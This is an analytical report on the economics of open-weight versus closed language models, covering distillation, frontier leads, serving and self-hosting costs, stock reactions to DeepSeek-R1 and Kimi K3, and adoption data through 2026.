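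But a distilled model that strays from its teacher's examples doesn't always fail, since a generally capable model may recover on its own. A rival can also start with distillation and then do its own reinforcement learning, which may have been the cheap part of making R1. Kimi K3 was not weak at long tasks, whatever Moonshot did or didn't copy to make it. When it was released, only Claude Fable 5 beat it on AA-Briefcase, a test made up of long business projects.

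Taboga's other reason is that developers can hide the reasoning that many models write out at length before they answer. A rival would learn more from this reasoning than from the answer, so developers withhold it or show only a summary. They also slow down accounts that seem to be collecting replies automatically. This makes distillation more expensive, but a rival can still collect the final answers, which may be enough to do well on benchmarks. Taboga concludes that nobody yet knows how much protection these measures give.

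### What a few months' lead is worth

In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $1 billion to train a model. Until a rival has one as good, the developer earns $250 million a month more than it would if it had to compete with an equal, so it recovers the training cost in four months. If a rival catches up after three months, the developer is $250 million short of recovering that cost. If the rival takes six months, the extra income exceeds the training cost by $500 million.

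With these figures, the developer loses money if its lead lasts for Raschka's three months and makes money if it lasts for Epoch's stricter six. The result also depends on how quickly customers leave. If a rival catches up after three months, but the extra income then halves each month instead of stopping at once, the developer earns another $125 million in the fourth month, $62.5 million in the fifth, about $31 million in the sixth, and so on. These sums add up to almost $250 million, nearly as much as a fourth month in the lead would bring in.

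A developer's lead over other closed developers may be much shorter than its lead over open-weight ones. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and Mantell and Stewart put GPT-6.1 Sol one point behind them. Closed rivals don't necessarily force the price down to the cost of running a model, because they have training costs to recover too. A host that downloads free weights has no training costs to recover, so it can make money at a much lower price.

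### What a developer needs besides the weights

Inventors were failing to profit from their inventions long before language models existed. In the late 1960s, an engineer at the British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which the economist David Teece calls the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The company lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, while competitors that started later did well.

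Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, argued that when others can easily imitate an invention, the profits may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola's syrup, which the company can keep secret, with the simplex algorithm (a mathematical method for finding the best solution to a planning problem), which is almost impossible to protect.

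Keeping a model's weights private prevents rivals from copying it, because customers can't work out the weights from the model's answers. Secrecy doesn't stop a rival from matching the model, though, since different weights can give equally good answers. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the protection against copying as well.

Teece also distinguishes general-purpose assets from specialised ones. A company can usually rent or buy general-purpose assets when it needs them, so they give little advantage. Specialised assets are harder to get. Accelerators are close to general-purpose because the same chips can run almost any model. A coding product that engineers have built around one model is specialised, and so is a security approval that took a bank a year to grant. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), Teece adds that firms using open-source technology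 depend even more on complementary assets because they can't rely on owning the technology. For machine learning, he mentions large amounts of good training data and a distinct product.

Taboga applies this idea to language models. A working service needs several things that published weights don't provide. It needs software that calls the model repeatedly and handles its failures, tools such as a web browser, and a search system that finds current information. It also needs machines that can answer quickly and a company that accepts responsibility under a contract. An insurer's claims application, for example, has to find the right policy and send it to the model with the letter, and someone has to be liable if the medical details leak.

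Moonshot ran short of one of these assets, computing power, almost immediately. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped accepting new retail subscribers three days later. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026), requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded the company's projections and were close to the limit of its machines. Moonshot reserved its capacity for existing subscribers and promised to reopen gradually. The Standard's *China's Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand IPO push* reported that the company was seeking new funding at the time and preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. At launch Moonshot had promised the weights but not yet published them, so other hosts could not serve the customers it turned away.

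General-purpose assets can therefore matter too when many buyers want them at once. Moonshot had one of the best models in the world but could not sell it to everyone who was willing to pay.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If complementary assets protect a company, its share price should fall less when a strong new open model appears. To examine this, Taboga compared the releases of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. Both models nearly matched the best closed ones, but only R1 was far cheaper than its competitors. The table gives some of the prices he collected, in dollars per million tokens.

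| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| | OpenAI o1-preview | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| | GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 |

DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview. K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced about 130 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' full set of tests, against a median of 63 million for other models. Running these tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with Sol but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared.

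He then measured how far share prices moved around each release. For R1 he compared the closing prices on 24 and 27 January 2025, and for K3 those on 15 and 17 July 2026. He chose the R1 dates because investors reacted only after the first reports on the model's use and quality had circulated.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
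| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |

The two US indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. According to Taboga, R1 made investors doubt how many chips the industry would need. If DeepSeek could train and run such a good model so cheaply, forecasts of Nvidia's sales looked too high. K3 added another good supplier but didn't suggest that AI had become much cheaper to make. The added competition was worst for companies with a similar product and little else to sell. Zhipu had made the best open-weight model before K3. Alibaba also publishes strong models, but it has a cloud business and an enormous online shop.

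Taboga doesn't claim that the two releases caused these movements. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also lowering their valuations of chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. He didn't try to separate these influences, and he chose the days partly by judgement.

The war can't easily explain why Zhipu fell by 35% while Alibaba fell by less than 1%. Complementary assets could explain the difference, but models are also a small part of Alibaba's business, so its shares might have barely moved even if K3 had made its models worthless. Taboga's account also has trouble explaining why Alphabet, which has more complementary assets than almost anyone, fell by 6.5% while futures linked to Anthropic fell by 1.8%. Those futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before Anthropic was a public company, so their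 prices may not be very informative. Zhipu and MiniMax have no data for January 2025, so nobody can check whether R1 would have hurt them as badly.

Investors can also be wrong. They sold Nvidia shares after R1 because they feared weaker demand, but Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Cheaper models led people to use more of them, and newer models used more tokens for each task.

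### Why the best model may keep its premium

A lead of a few months seems to be valuable to the companies that sell the best closed models. The number of tokens that customers of the router OpenRouter bought from the closed models of four leading American developers grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, according to Taboga. Open-weight models were only months behind throughout. More tokens don't necessarily mean more profit, and Anthropic spent more than half of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 on computing, but its customers were plainly willing to pay for something they could not get from a free model.

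A slightly better model can be worth a much higher price if mistakes are expensive. Suppose a closed model costs $10 for each programming task and an open-weight one costs $2, but the open-weight model fails on one more task in every ten. Each failure takes a programmer an hour to fix, at $100. The open-weight model saves $8 a task but adds an average of $10 in wages. For a task such as sorting emails, where a mistake costs almost nothing, the cheaper model is the better choice.

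The best closed models have an advantage in some demanding work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. That lead corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. But K3 was ahead in building websites and almost level in command-line work. Developers ran most of these comparisons themselves.

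Closed developers could keep most of the revenue even if open models handled most queries. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave perhaps 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also quotes Mozilla's technology chief, who said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. If each query in the remaining 5% cost 50 times as much as the others, that 5% would account for about 72% of spending. Mozilla has found that open models handle about a third of usage but earn 4% of the revenue.

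The set of tasks that only the best models can do also keeps changing. The newsletter Interconnects argues that a task becomes much cheaper as soon as an open model can do it, but that by then the best closed models can do new, more valuable tasks. Within days of K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold back finished models for such moments, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. Each model may lose its premium within months, as the argument predicts, while a developer that keeps producing better models can continue to charge a premium.

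Such a developer may also find it easier to stay ahead. It can see which answers its customers accept or correct, and train its next model on that information. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning from this kind of feedback could let closed developers pull ahead. A company that only publishes weights learns little from its users, because they run the model on other machines. Moonshot and DeepSeek also run their own services, so they get some feedback, but not from customers who use another host.

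AI could widen the lead further by speeding up research. A developer can use its newest model to write code and run experiments for the next one, even before selling the newest model to anyone. If this doubled the pace of improvement at the leading companies, a rival that stayed three months behind would be twice as far behind in ability. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index, more than the earlier trend predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). One score can't show whether progress has sped up for good, or whether AI research assistants were the reason.

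Rivals can also use AI for research, including the closed models on sale. They would fall further behind only if the leaders kept their best research models to themselves, or if faster research needed more accelerators than a smaller company could get. Moonshot came close to the frontier with K3 despite having, in the words of Interconnects, "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI. K3.1 Pro was then 64 days behind the closed frontier, down from 95 days for K3, so by that measure the leaders had not yet widened their lead.

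## When is running your own copy cheaper than paying per token?

Suppose an open-weight model summarises an insurer's letters well enough. The insurer can pay a host by the token or run its own copy on a rented server. The server costs the same whether or not it is busy, so the cost per token of running a copy depends mostly on how much work the insurer has for it.

### The serving-cost formula

Let H be the hourly cost of a server, R the number of tokens it can produce in an hour at full load, and U its utilisation, meaning the share of R that it actually produces. A million tokens then cost

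C = 1,000,000 × H / (R × U).

Suppose a server costs $24 an hour and produces 5,000 tokens a second at full load. That makes 18 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $1.33. If the insurer's letters use only a quarter of this capacity, the server still costs $24 an hour, and the cost of a million tokens rises to $5.33. If a host sells the same model for $3 per million tokens, running your own copy is cheaper when utilisation is above the full-load cost divided by the host's price, which is $1.33 / $3, or about 44%.

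The insurer could spend the $24 hourly rent on 8 million tokens from the host instead, so its own server pays off only if it averages more than 8 million tokens an hour, including nights and weekends. A faster server at the same rent has the same break-even volume but can produce more tokens beyond it.

### Batching, memory and model design

A server can run all day and still have low utilisation if it serves few users at once. To produce a token, an accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. If many users are waiting, it can read the weights once and produce a token for each of them, which engineers call batching. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware, tested this with Kimi K3 on a server with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators. A single user received 101 tokens a second. With 64 users, each received about 27 a second,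 but the server produced 1,759 a second in total, so each token cost about a seventeenth as much.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measures how the request rate affects the cost per token. Patil ran the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B on two Nvidia H100 accelerators that together cost $13.96 an hour, using requests with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens each. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. Standard monitoring tools can show an accelerator as busy in both cases, so a company that relies on them may think its server is at capacity when most of that capacity is unused.

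Larger batches slow down each user, and the server needs memory for every conversation in progress. R therefore depends partly on the service quality the operator chooses. On a coding workload, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 7,855 tokens a second per accelerator when each user gets 30 tokens a second, but only 2,027 when each user gets 200. Those totals include input tokens, so they are much higher than counts of output tokens alone.

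The size of the model sets a minimum for H, because the accelerators must have enough memory for all the weights. This is a particular problem with mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the server still has to hold every expert. Batching also works less well. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, so in a batch of 64 users each expert handles two tokens on average, and the server reads almost all the weights to do very little work with each.

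A large host can lower its cost per token by spreading the experts over many machines and combining the requests of thousands of users. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, estimate that R1 costs about $21 per million output tokens on one server with eight H100s and $0.26 on a cluster of 96. They argue for a rival chip and assume only sixteen users on the single server. With a hundred users, each getting six tokens a second, the single server's cost falls to $9.41.

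Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, saves memory and increases speed. When Patil went from 16 bits to 8, the maximum output of two mixture-of-experts models rose by 69% and 74%, and that of an ordinary model by 31%. The gain depends on the hardware. On older A100 accelerators, which have no circuits for this 8-bit format, the ordinary model lost its advantage.

### Kimi K3 on rented accelerators

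Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 in a quantised form that stores most weights in about half a byte each, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes. Eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators have 1,536 gigabytes of memory in total, about 25 gigabytes too little, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the project that makes vLLM, a popular program for serving models, names eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators as the easiest choice. For production traffic, the recipe in vLLM's *Kimi K3* calls for more than one machine, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators.

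Two days after the weights came out, the security company Bollwerk ran K3 on eight B300s rented from the cloud company Modal for $56.79 an hour. Kummer reports in *It's Time to Deploy* that output levelled off at 5,240 tokens a second, or $3.01 per million tokens, compared with the $15 Moonshot charges. The table applies Kummer's throughput measurement to the list prices that Thunder Compute collected from other clouds in October 2026.

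| Cloud | Eight B300s, per hour | Cost per million output tokens at full load | Break-even utilisation | Break-even output per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | $56.79 | $3.01 | 20% | 91 million tokens |
| Runpod | $71.92 | $3.81 | 25% | 115 million |
| Nebius | $76.00 | $4.03 | 27% | 122 million |
| Oracle | $120.00 | $6.36 | 42% | 192 million |
| AWS | $142.42 | $7.55 | 50% | 228 million |

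The server also has to process the customer's text. Kummer's server could process 21,500 new input tokens a second when it did nothing else, at $0.73 per million, while Moonshot charges $3. If each of the insurer's letters has 4,000 tokens and K3 writes 1,500 tokens in reply, including its reasoning, Moonshot would charge about 3.5 cents a letter. At full load, the Modal server would process each letter and write the reply in about half a second of server time, at a cost of three quarters of a cent. To break even, the insurer would need about 40,000 letters a day on Modal and 99,000 on AWS.

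Those estimates may be too favourable, because Kummer measured reading and writing separately. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports a small host's test of one B300 server doing both at once, with 8,192 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. The server could give 16 users at least 32 tokens a second each, for a total of 552. Under heavier load, the total reached 907. At Moonshot's prices, an hour of this work would cost $79 at the lower speed and $129 at the higher one, so a customer renting from Modal would break even at 72% or 44% utilisation, respectively. On AWS, at $142.42 an hour, the server would cost more than Moonshot's service even if it were always full.

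Running your own server is even less likely to save money when the work sends the same text repeatedly, as a coding assistant does when it resends a long conversation at every step. A host can cache the earlier calculations, and Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens for input it has already processed. Kummer's server cost about $0.35 per million tokens, and only when it was running at full capacity.

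Kummer's company didn't have enough work to fill the server. Its six test runs, which analysed company filings, took 38 minutes and cost $6.00 each in rent. The same run cost $2.24 through Moonshot's service and would have cost about $1.40 on a full server.

The comparison also depends on hosts' prices not changing. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that seven hosts offered K3 through OpenRouter when Moonshot released the weights, and that most charged the same as Moonshot. If competition cut the output price to $5, the break-even utilisation on Modal would rise from 20% to 60%.

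### Staff, spare capacity and ageing hardware

Someone has to install the model, update the software and respond to server failures at any hour. Suppose the insurer with the $24 server pays $10,000 a month for part of an engineer's time and rents a second server as a reserve. Its monthly bill rises from $17,280 to $44,560, enough to buy almost 15 billion tokens from the $3 host. One server can produce at most 13 billion, so the insurer can't break even while the second stands idle. Engineering time and reserve servers are a smaller share of the bill in a bigger operation, and a company with ten working servers, one in reserve and $20,000 of monthly engineering time would break even at 54% utilisation.

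Buying the hardware can bring H down. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of a system with eight B300s at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $23 an hour. That is less than half of Modal's rent, but the buyer needs five years of work for the machine, and the paper warns that the cost per token will be higher if use is low or comes in bursts. Thunder Compute gives a purchase price of $550,000 to $650,000. At $600,000, the hardware alone costs about $14 an hour over five years, or $34 an hour over two.

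The hardware's useful life may be closer to two years if the buyer wants to run the latest models. Eight B200s can hold Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, but not K3. Older chips can also become too expensive to use long before they break. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* estimates that K3 costs $4.85 per million tokens on Nvidia's older H200 accelerators and between 5 and 22 cents on its newer GB300 systems, even though an H200 costs about half as much per hour. The H200s in this comparison could serve only about one user at a time. Their owner could still use them to run a smaller model.

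A company that rents by the hour can switch to newer chips when they arrive, but it risks rent increases. The investor Tunguz found that renting a B200 cost $0.28 an hour more than renting an H200 in November 2025, when supply was plentiful, and $1.80 more by the second quarter of 2026.

### What break-even studies assume

Published studies disagree widely about when self-hosting saves money, largely because they assume different levels of use and compare it with different alternatives. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) compares nine open-weight models with the leading closed ones and calculates how many months a purchased machine takes to pay for itself.

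| Open-weight model | Hardware | Purchase cost | Months to break even with GPT-5 | Months to break even with Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | One RTX 5090, a gaming card | $2,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Two A100s | $30,000 | 30.9 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2 | Sixteen A100s | $240,000 | 69.3 | 8.7 |

Pan and colleagues assume the machine runs at full load for eight hours every working day. They count hardware and electricity, but not staff. They recommend small models to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but their calculation assumes the gaming card produces 114 million tokens a month with Qwen3-30B. At 10 million, the card would take more than two years to break even with GPT-5, instead of two and a half months.

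The payback time depends even more on which rented model you compare against. Claude 4 Opus cost $75 per million output tokens, so almost any alternative would be cheaper. But a customer willing to use Kimi K2 could also rent it. If a host charged $2 per million tokens, the 507 million tokens that the sixteen A100s produce in a month would cost about $1,000. After electricity costs, the machine would take about 24 years to pay for itself. This may overstate the payback time, since Pan and colleagues assume that all sixteen A100s together produce only 800 tokens a second, and larger batches might produce many more.

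Patil criticises the full-load assumption. Across the setups he tested on H100s, a million tokens cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much at one request a second as at full load. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compares small models on gaming cards with cheap cloud services at different daily volumes. In one case, an RTX 5090 would take 8,772 days (24 years) to break even at a million tokens a day. At thirty times that volume, it would take less than ten months.

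In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a developer's Claude bill was $8,785, while reserving four B200s for the same developer cost $10,752. Sharing the machine with colleagues cut the developer's portion to $2,560. But Claude processed 16.9 times as many tokens, most of them cheap because of caching, so it cost the least per token of the three options. The comparison can't show which option was the best deal because it is unclear how much of the extra processing was useful.

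CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, cites a break-even point of 5 to 10 million tokens a day in *Why Open Models Can Win on Enterprise Cost and Control*, but doesn't explain which server or model this refers to. The range is plausible if a small model on one H100, at about $77 a day, replaces a service that charges $15 per million tokens. It would be far too low for K3, which needs 91 million output tokens a day to break even on the cheapest server in the table above.

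### DeepSeek's serving costs in 2025

Hosts rarely publish their costs, but DeepSeek did on 1 March 2025. Over 24 hours, its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. The Decoder reported that 56.3% of the input came from a cache. This work required an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China under the 2022 US export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, the chips cost $87,072 for the day, or about 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input.

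DeepSeek then calculated that its revenue would have been $562,027 if every customer had paid R1's full price, which is 545% more than the cost. Companies usually report margins as a share of revenue, and by that measure the profit would have been about 85%.

DeepSeek called this revenue theoretical and said the real figure was "substantially lower", according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the reasons: V3 was much cheaper than R1, people used the website and app for free, and customers got a discount at night. The cost figure covered only the accelerators, not training, research or salaries.

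The assumed rent was reasonable for the time. In *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, Lee puts long-term rents for the similar H100 at about $1.75 to $2.50 an hour. However, DeepSeek counted accelerators only while they were serving customers. It needed 2,224 at the busiest time and moved some to research and training at night. A company with no other use for them would have had to pay for all 2,224 around the clock, which comes to $106,752 a day, or 23% more than DeepSeek counted.

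The disclosure is therefore weak evidence about DeepSeek's profits, but it shows how cheaply a large host could already serve a big model in early 2025. DeepSeek spread R1's experts across many machines, which Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* describes as a way to enlarge the batches. An insurer with a single server could not copy this arrangement, even though it could download the same weights.

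### Why hosts can keep their machines busy

A company that runs its own model needs enough capacity for its busiest periods. Suppose its demand averages 1,000 tokens a second with a standard deviation of 1,000. To cover the average plus two standard deviations, it has to rent capacity for 3,000 tokens a second, and on average it uses a third of that.

A host with 100 such customers needs much less than 100 times the capacity. If their demand varies independently, their combined demand averages 100,000 tokens a second, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of customers, to 10,000. By the same rule, the host needs capacity for 120,000 tokens a second and uses 83% of it on average. With the server from the first example, a million tokens would cost the company $4.00 on its own and the host $1.60. The host could charge $3 and both would be better off.

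Most offices are busy at the same hours, so real customers' demand isn't independent, and pooling customers can't remove a peak they share. A host can offset that peak by finding customers in other time zones, selling cheap overnight processing or, like DeepSeek, using the machines for something else.

Pooled demand also makes larger equipment worthwhile. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, the GB300 system, which links 72 accelerators in one rack, served about 171 coding sessions at once, while a B300 setup served about seven at the same speed. The rack cost 74% less per token, although each accelerator cost almost the same per hour. SemiAnalysis estimates that the largest cloud companies pay $2.26 an hour to own and run a B300, less than a third of Modal's rent. Some of them also design their own chips.

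Customers benefit from these savings only if hosts compete on price. K3 launched at $15 per million output tokens, about five times what Kummer paid on a full rented server. With a margin that wide, customers can save money by running their own copy even if they are much less efficient than a host.

### Workloads that suit self-hosting

A company can collect work that isn't urgent until there is enough to fill a server. An insurer, for example, might summarise the day's letters overnight. Kummer cut K3's loading time from 31 minutes to 11, which lowered the cost of starting the server to about $20. He recommends letting work build up, running the server at full load for an hour and then shutting it down. A company that rents by the second can do this without paying for idle time, if accelerators are available when it wants them.

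A single popular product can generate enough steady work to make running your own copy cheaper. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that runs Alibaba's Qwen3 models on its operator's own machines. The estimated cost, based on measured utilisation, is about $200,000 a year, compared with $6 million for a closed model at list price. The lower figure excludes staff and model development, but adding $2 million for those would still leave most of the saving.

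Small models need less traffic to justify a server because they run on cheaper hardware. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to follow specific office procedures, at a one-time cost of $50 to $80. The model ran on a single A100 at $2.50 an hour and cost about 65 times less per token than Claude Sonnet 4.5. At Sonnet's price of $15 per million output tokens, the A100 covers its hourly cost if it produces 46 tokens a second.

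Much of that saving comes from using a smaller model, and the company could get some of it without running a server. If a host offered the same small model for 20 cents per million tokens, the A100 would have to produce about 3,500 tokens a second to be cheaper. The assistant's $6 million comparison has the same weakness, because it omits the price of renting Qwen3 from a host.

A company can also run its own server for steady demand and send the rest to a host. Suppose it needs 10,000 tokens a second for eight hours a day and 4,000 for the other sixteen, and a server that costs $24 an hour can produce 5,000 a second. The first server would run at 87% of capacity and produce tokens for about $1.54 per million. A second server would be used only during the eight busy hours, so its tokens would cost $4 per million. Buying those tokens from the host at $3 per million would be cheaper. The host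 can also take over when the company's server fails, so the company doesn't have to pay for a spare.

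## What besides price decides whether customers hold the weights?

A customer can hold a model's weights only if it chooses an open-weight model over a closed one. In 2025 customers sent most of their work to closed models, although open-weight ones were much cheaper. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied traffic on the router OpenRouter from May to September of that year and found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and brought in 96% of the revenue.

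### Price and quality in 2025

Nagle and Yue report that open-weight models cost on average 15.66% as much as closed ones over the whole period, or about a sixth. For the summer alone, the averages were $0.23 per million tokens for open-weight models and $1.86 for closed ones, about an eightfold difference. Both comparisons count the most-used models more heavily and include only the price of input tokens, which far outnumber output tokens.

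Open-weight models scored 89.6% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. A score 10% lower can mean 40% more mistakes. If a closed model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and an open-weight one answers 72, the open-weight model makes 28 mistakes and the closed one makes 20.

Customers passed over open-weight models that were both better and cheaper. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. Qwen was also better at programming, yet people used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that open-weight models got 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores. The effect is weaker in some versions of the calculation, and the estimate can't separate the effect of openness from the effects of things that often go with it, such as a less familiar brand.

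### How the $25 billion estimate works

Nagle and Yue then calculated how much customers would save by switching:

1. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model on OpenRouter and looked for an open-weight model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark.
2. If they found one, they recalculated the bill as if all the closed model's tokens had gone to the open-weight model. Otherwise they left the bill unchanged.
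3. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three ways of picking a replacement: the highest score, the lowest price or the best value. Spending fell by between 57.4% and 80.0%, with a median of 70.6%.
4. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, so they applied the median to an estimate of all spending on model access. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures had put this at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, which Nagle and Yue projected to $35.1 billion for the year.

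The result is

$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion.

The market figure may be too high. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts all enterprise spending on deployed AI in 2025 at $33 billion, including applications as well as access to models. But Nagle and Yue also estimated the market's size from Google's token counts and from OpenAI's revenue, which give savings of $30.2 billion and $42.6 billion.

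The calculation also assumes that the replacement would use the same number of tokens, though some models need many more than others for the same work. And customers could have saved some of that money by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper closed one.

Nagle and Yue read the $24.8 billion as a rough measure of how much customers care about things that prices and benchmarks leave out, such as legal protection and the work of switching, and not simply as waste. Some of it may also come from customers who hadn't heard of the better model, or who wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors.

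Customers were already saving a much smaller amount. If open-weight models had disappeared, their users would have had to pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year for closed models that were at least as good.

### The shift to open-weight models in 2026

Closed models lost their lead on OpenRouter within a year. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of its tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. Weekly use of these models almost tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, but use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold, from 2.9 to 44.8 trillion. Those other models include some closed ones, so the 23% is not directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80%. Tunguz, who compared all open and closed models in mid-2026, found that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens.

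Open-weight models therefore seem to have won mostly new work. Much of that work was programming, which grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half during 2025, according to Dataconomy. Menlo Ventures reports that agents, programs that use a model to carry out many steps on their own, now account for 80% of the tokens. An agent may call a model 50 times to finish one task, so its owner has a strong reason to look for cheap tokens.

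OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so Nagle and Yue expect them to try open-weight models more readily than other customers do. Some of the tokens were free, because makers of programming tools gave customers access to a model as a promotion.

Other sources help show how far the shift extends beyond OpenRouter. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs its own router and publishes monthly figures. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives those for June, and a later Vercel report gives those for July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives the August figures. The data company Databricks tracks models used by more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026), and *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*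 (Blake, 2026) reports the open-weight share. Menlo Ventures' figures draw on a survey of 400 decision-makers at US companies.

| Data | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 9% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Menlo Ventures' survey | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
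| Databricks | November 2026 | 31% | No figure |

The companies behind these figures all have a financial interest in them. Vercel and Databricks sell routers, which are more useful to customers who use many models, and Menlo Ventures has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Still, the open-weight share rose in all the data for 2026, though at Databricks it was only 7.3% in July.

Open-weight models' share of spending is much lower than their share of tokens because their tokens are cheap. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo Ventures' survey, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If 19% of tokens are bought at $0.13 and 81% at $0.70, open models receive about 4% of the money, which matches the survey's finding. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's income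 per token also fell by about 60% as cheap Chinese models came to supply more than half of its traffic.

Many customers use both open-weight and closed models, and keep the more expensive closed ones for difficult work. DeepSeek accounted for nearly a third of the tokens used by coding agents on Vercel's router in July, while Anthropic accounted for more than four fifths of the spending.

Few companies pay for open-weight models so far. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites spending data from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers buy. In July 2026, 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI paid a platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's customers included 43.5% of businesses and OpenAI's included 39.7%, and both companies were still gaining.

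All these figures are better evidence of which models customers choose than of who holds the weights. Little of what companies run on their own machines passes through routers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to run them, because hosts can run the models for them.

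### Reasons to rent

Companies change models for several reasons besides price. In a 2024 Menlo Ventures survey that Willison (2024) quotes, 46% of organisations named security and safety as a reason, 44% named price and 42% named performance.

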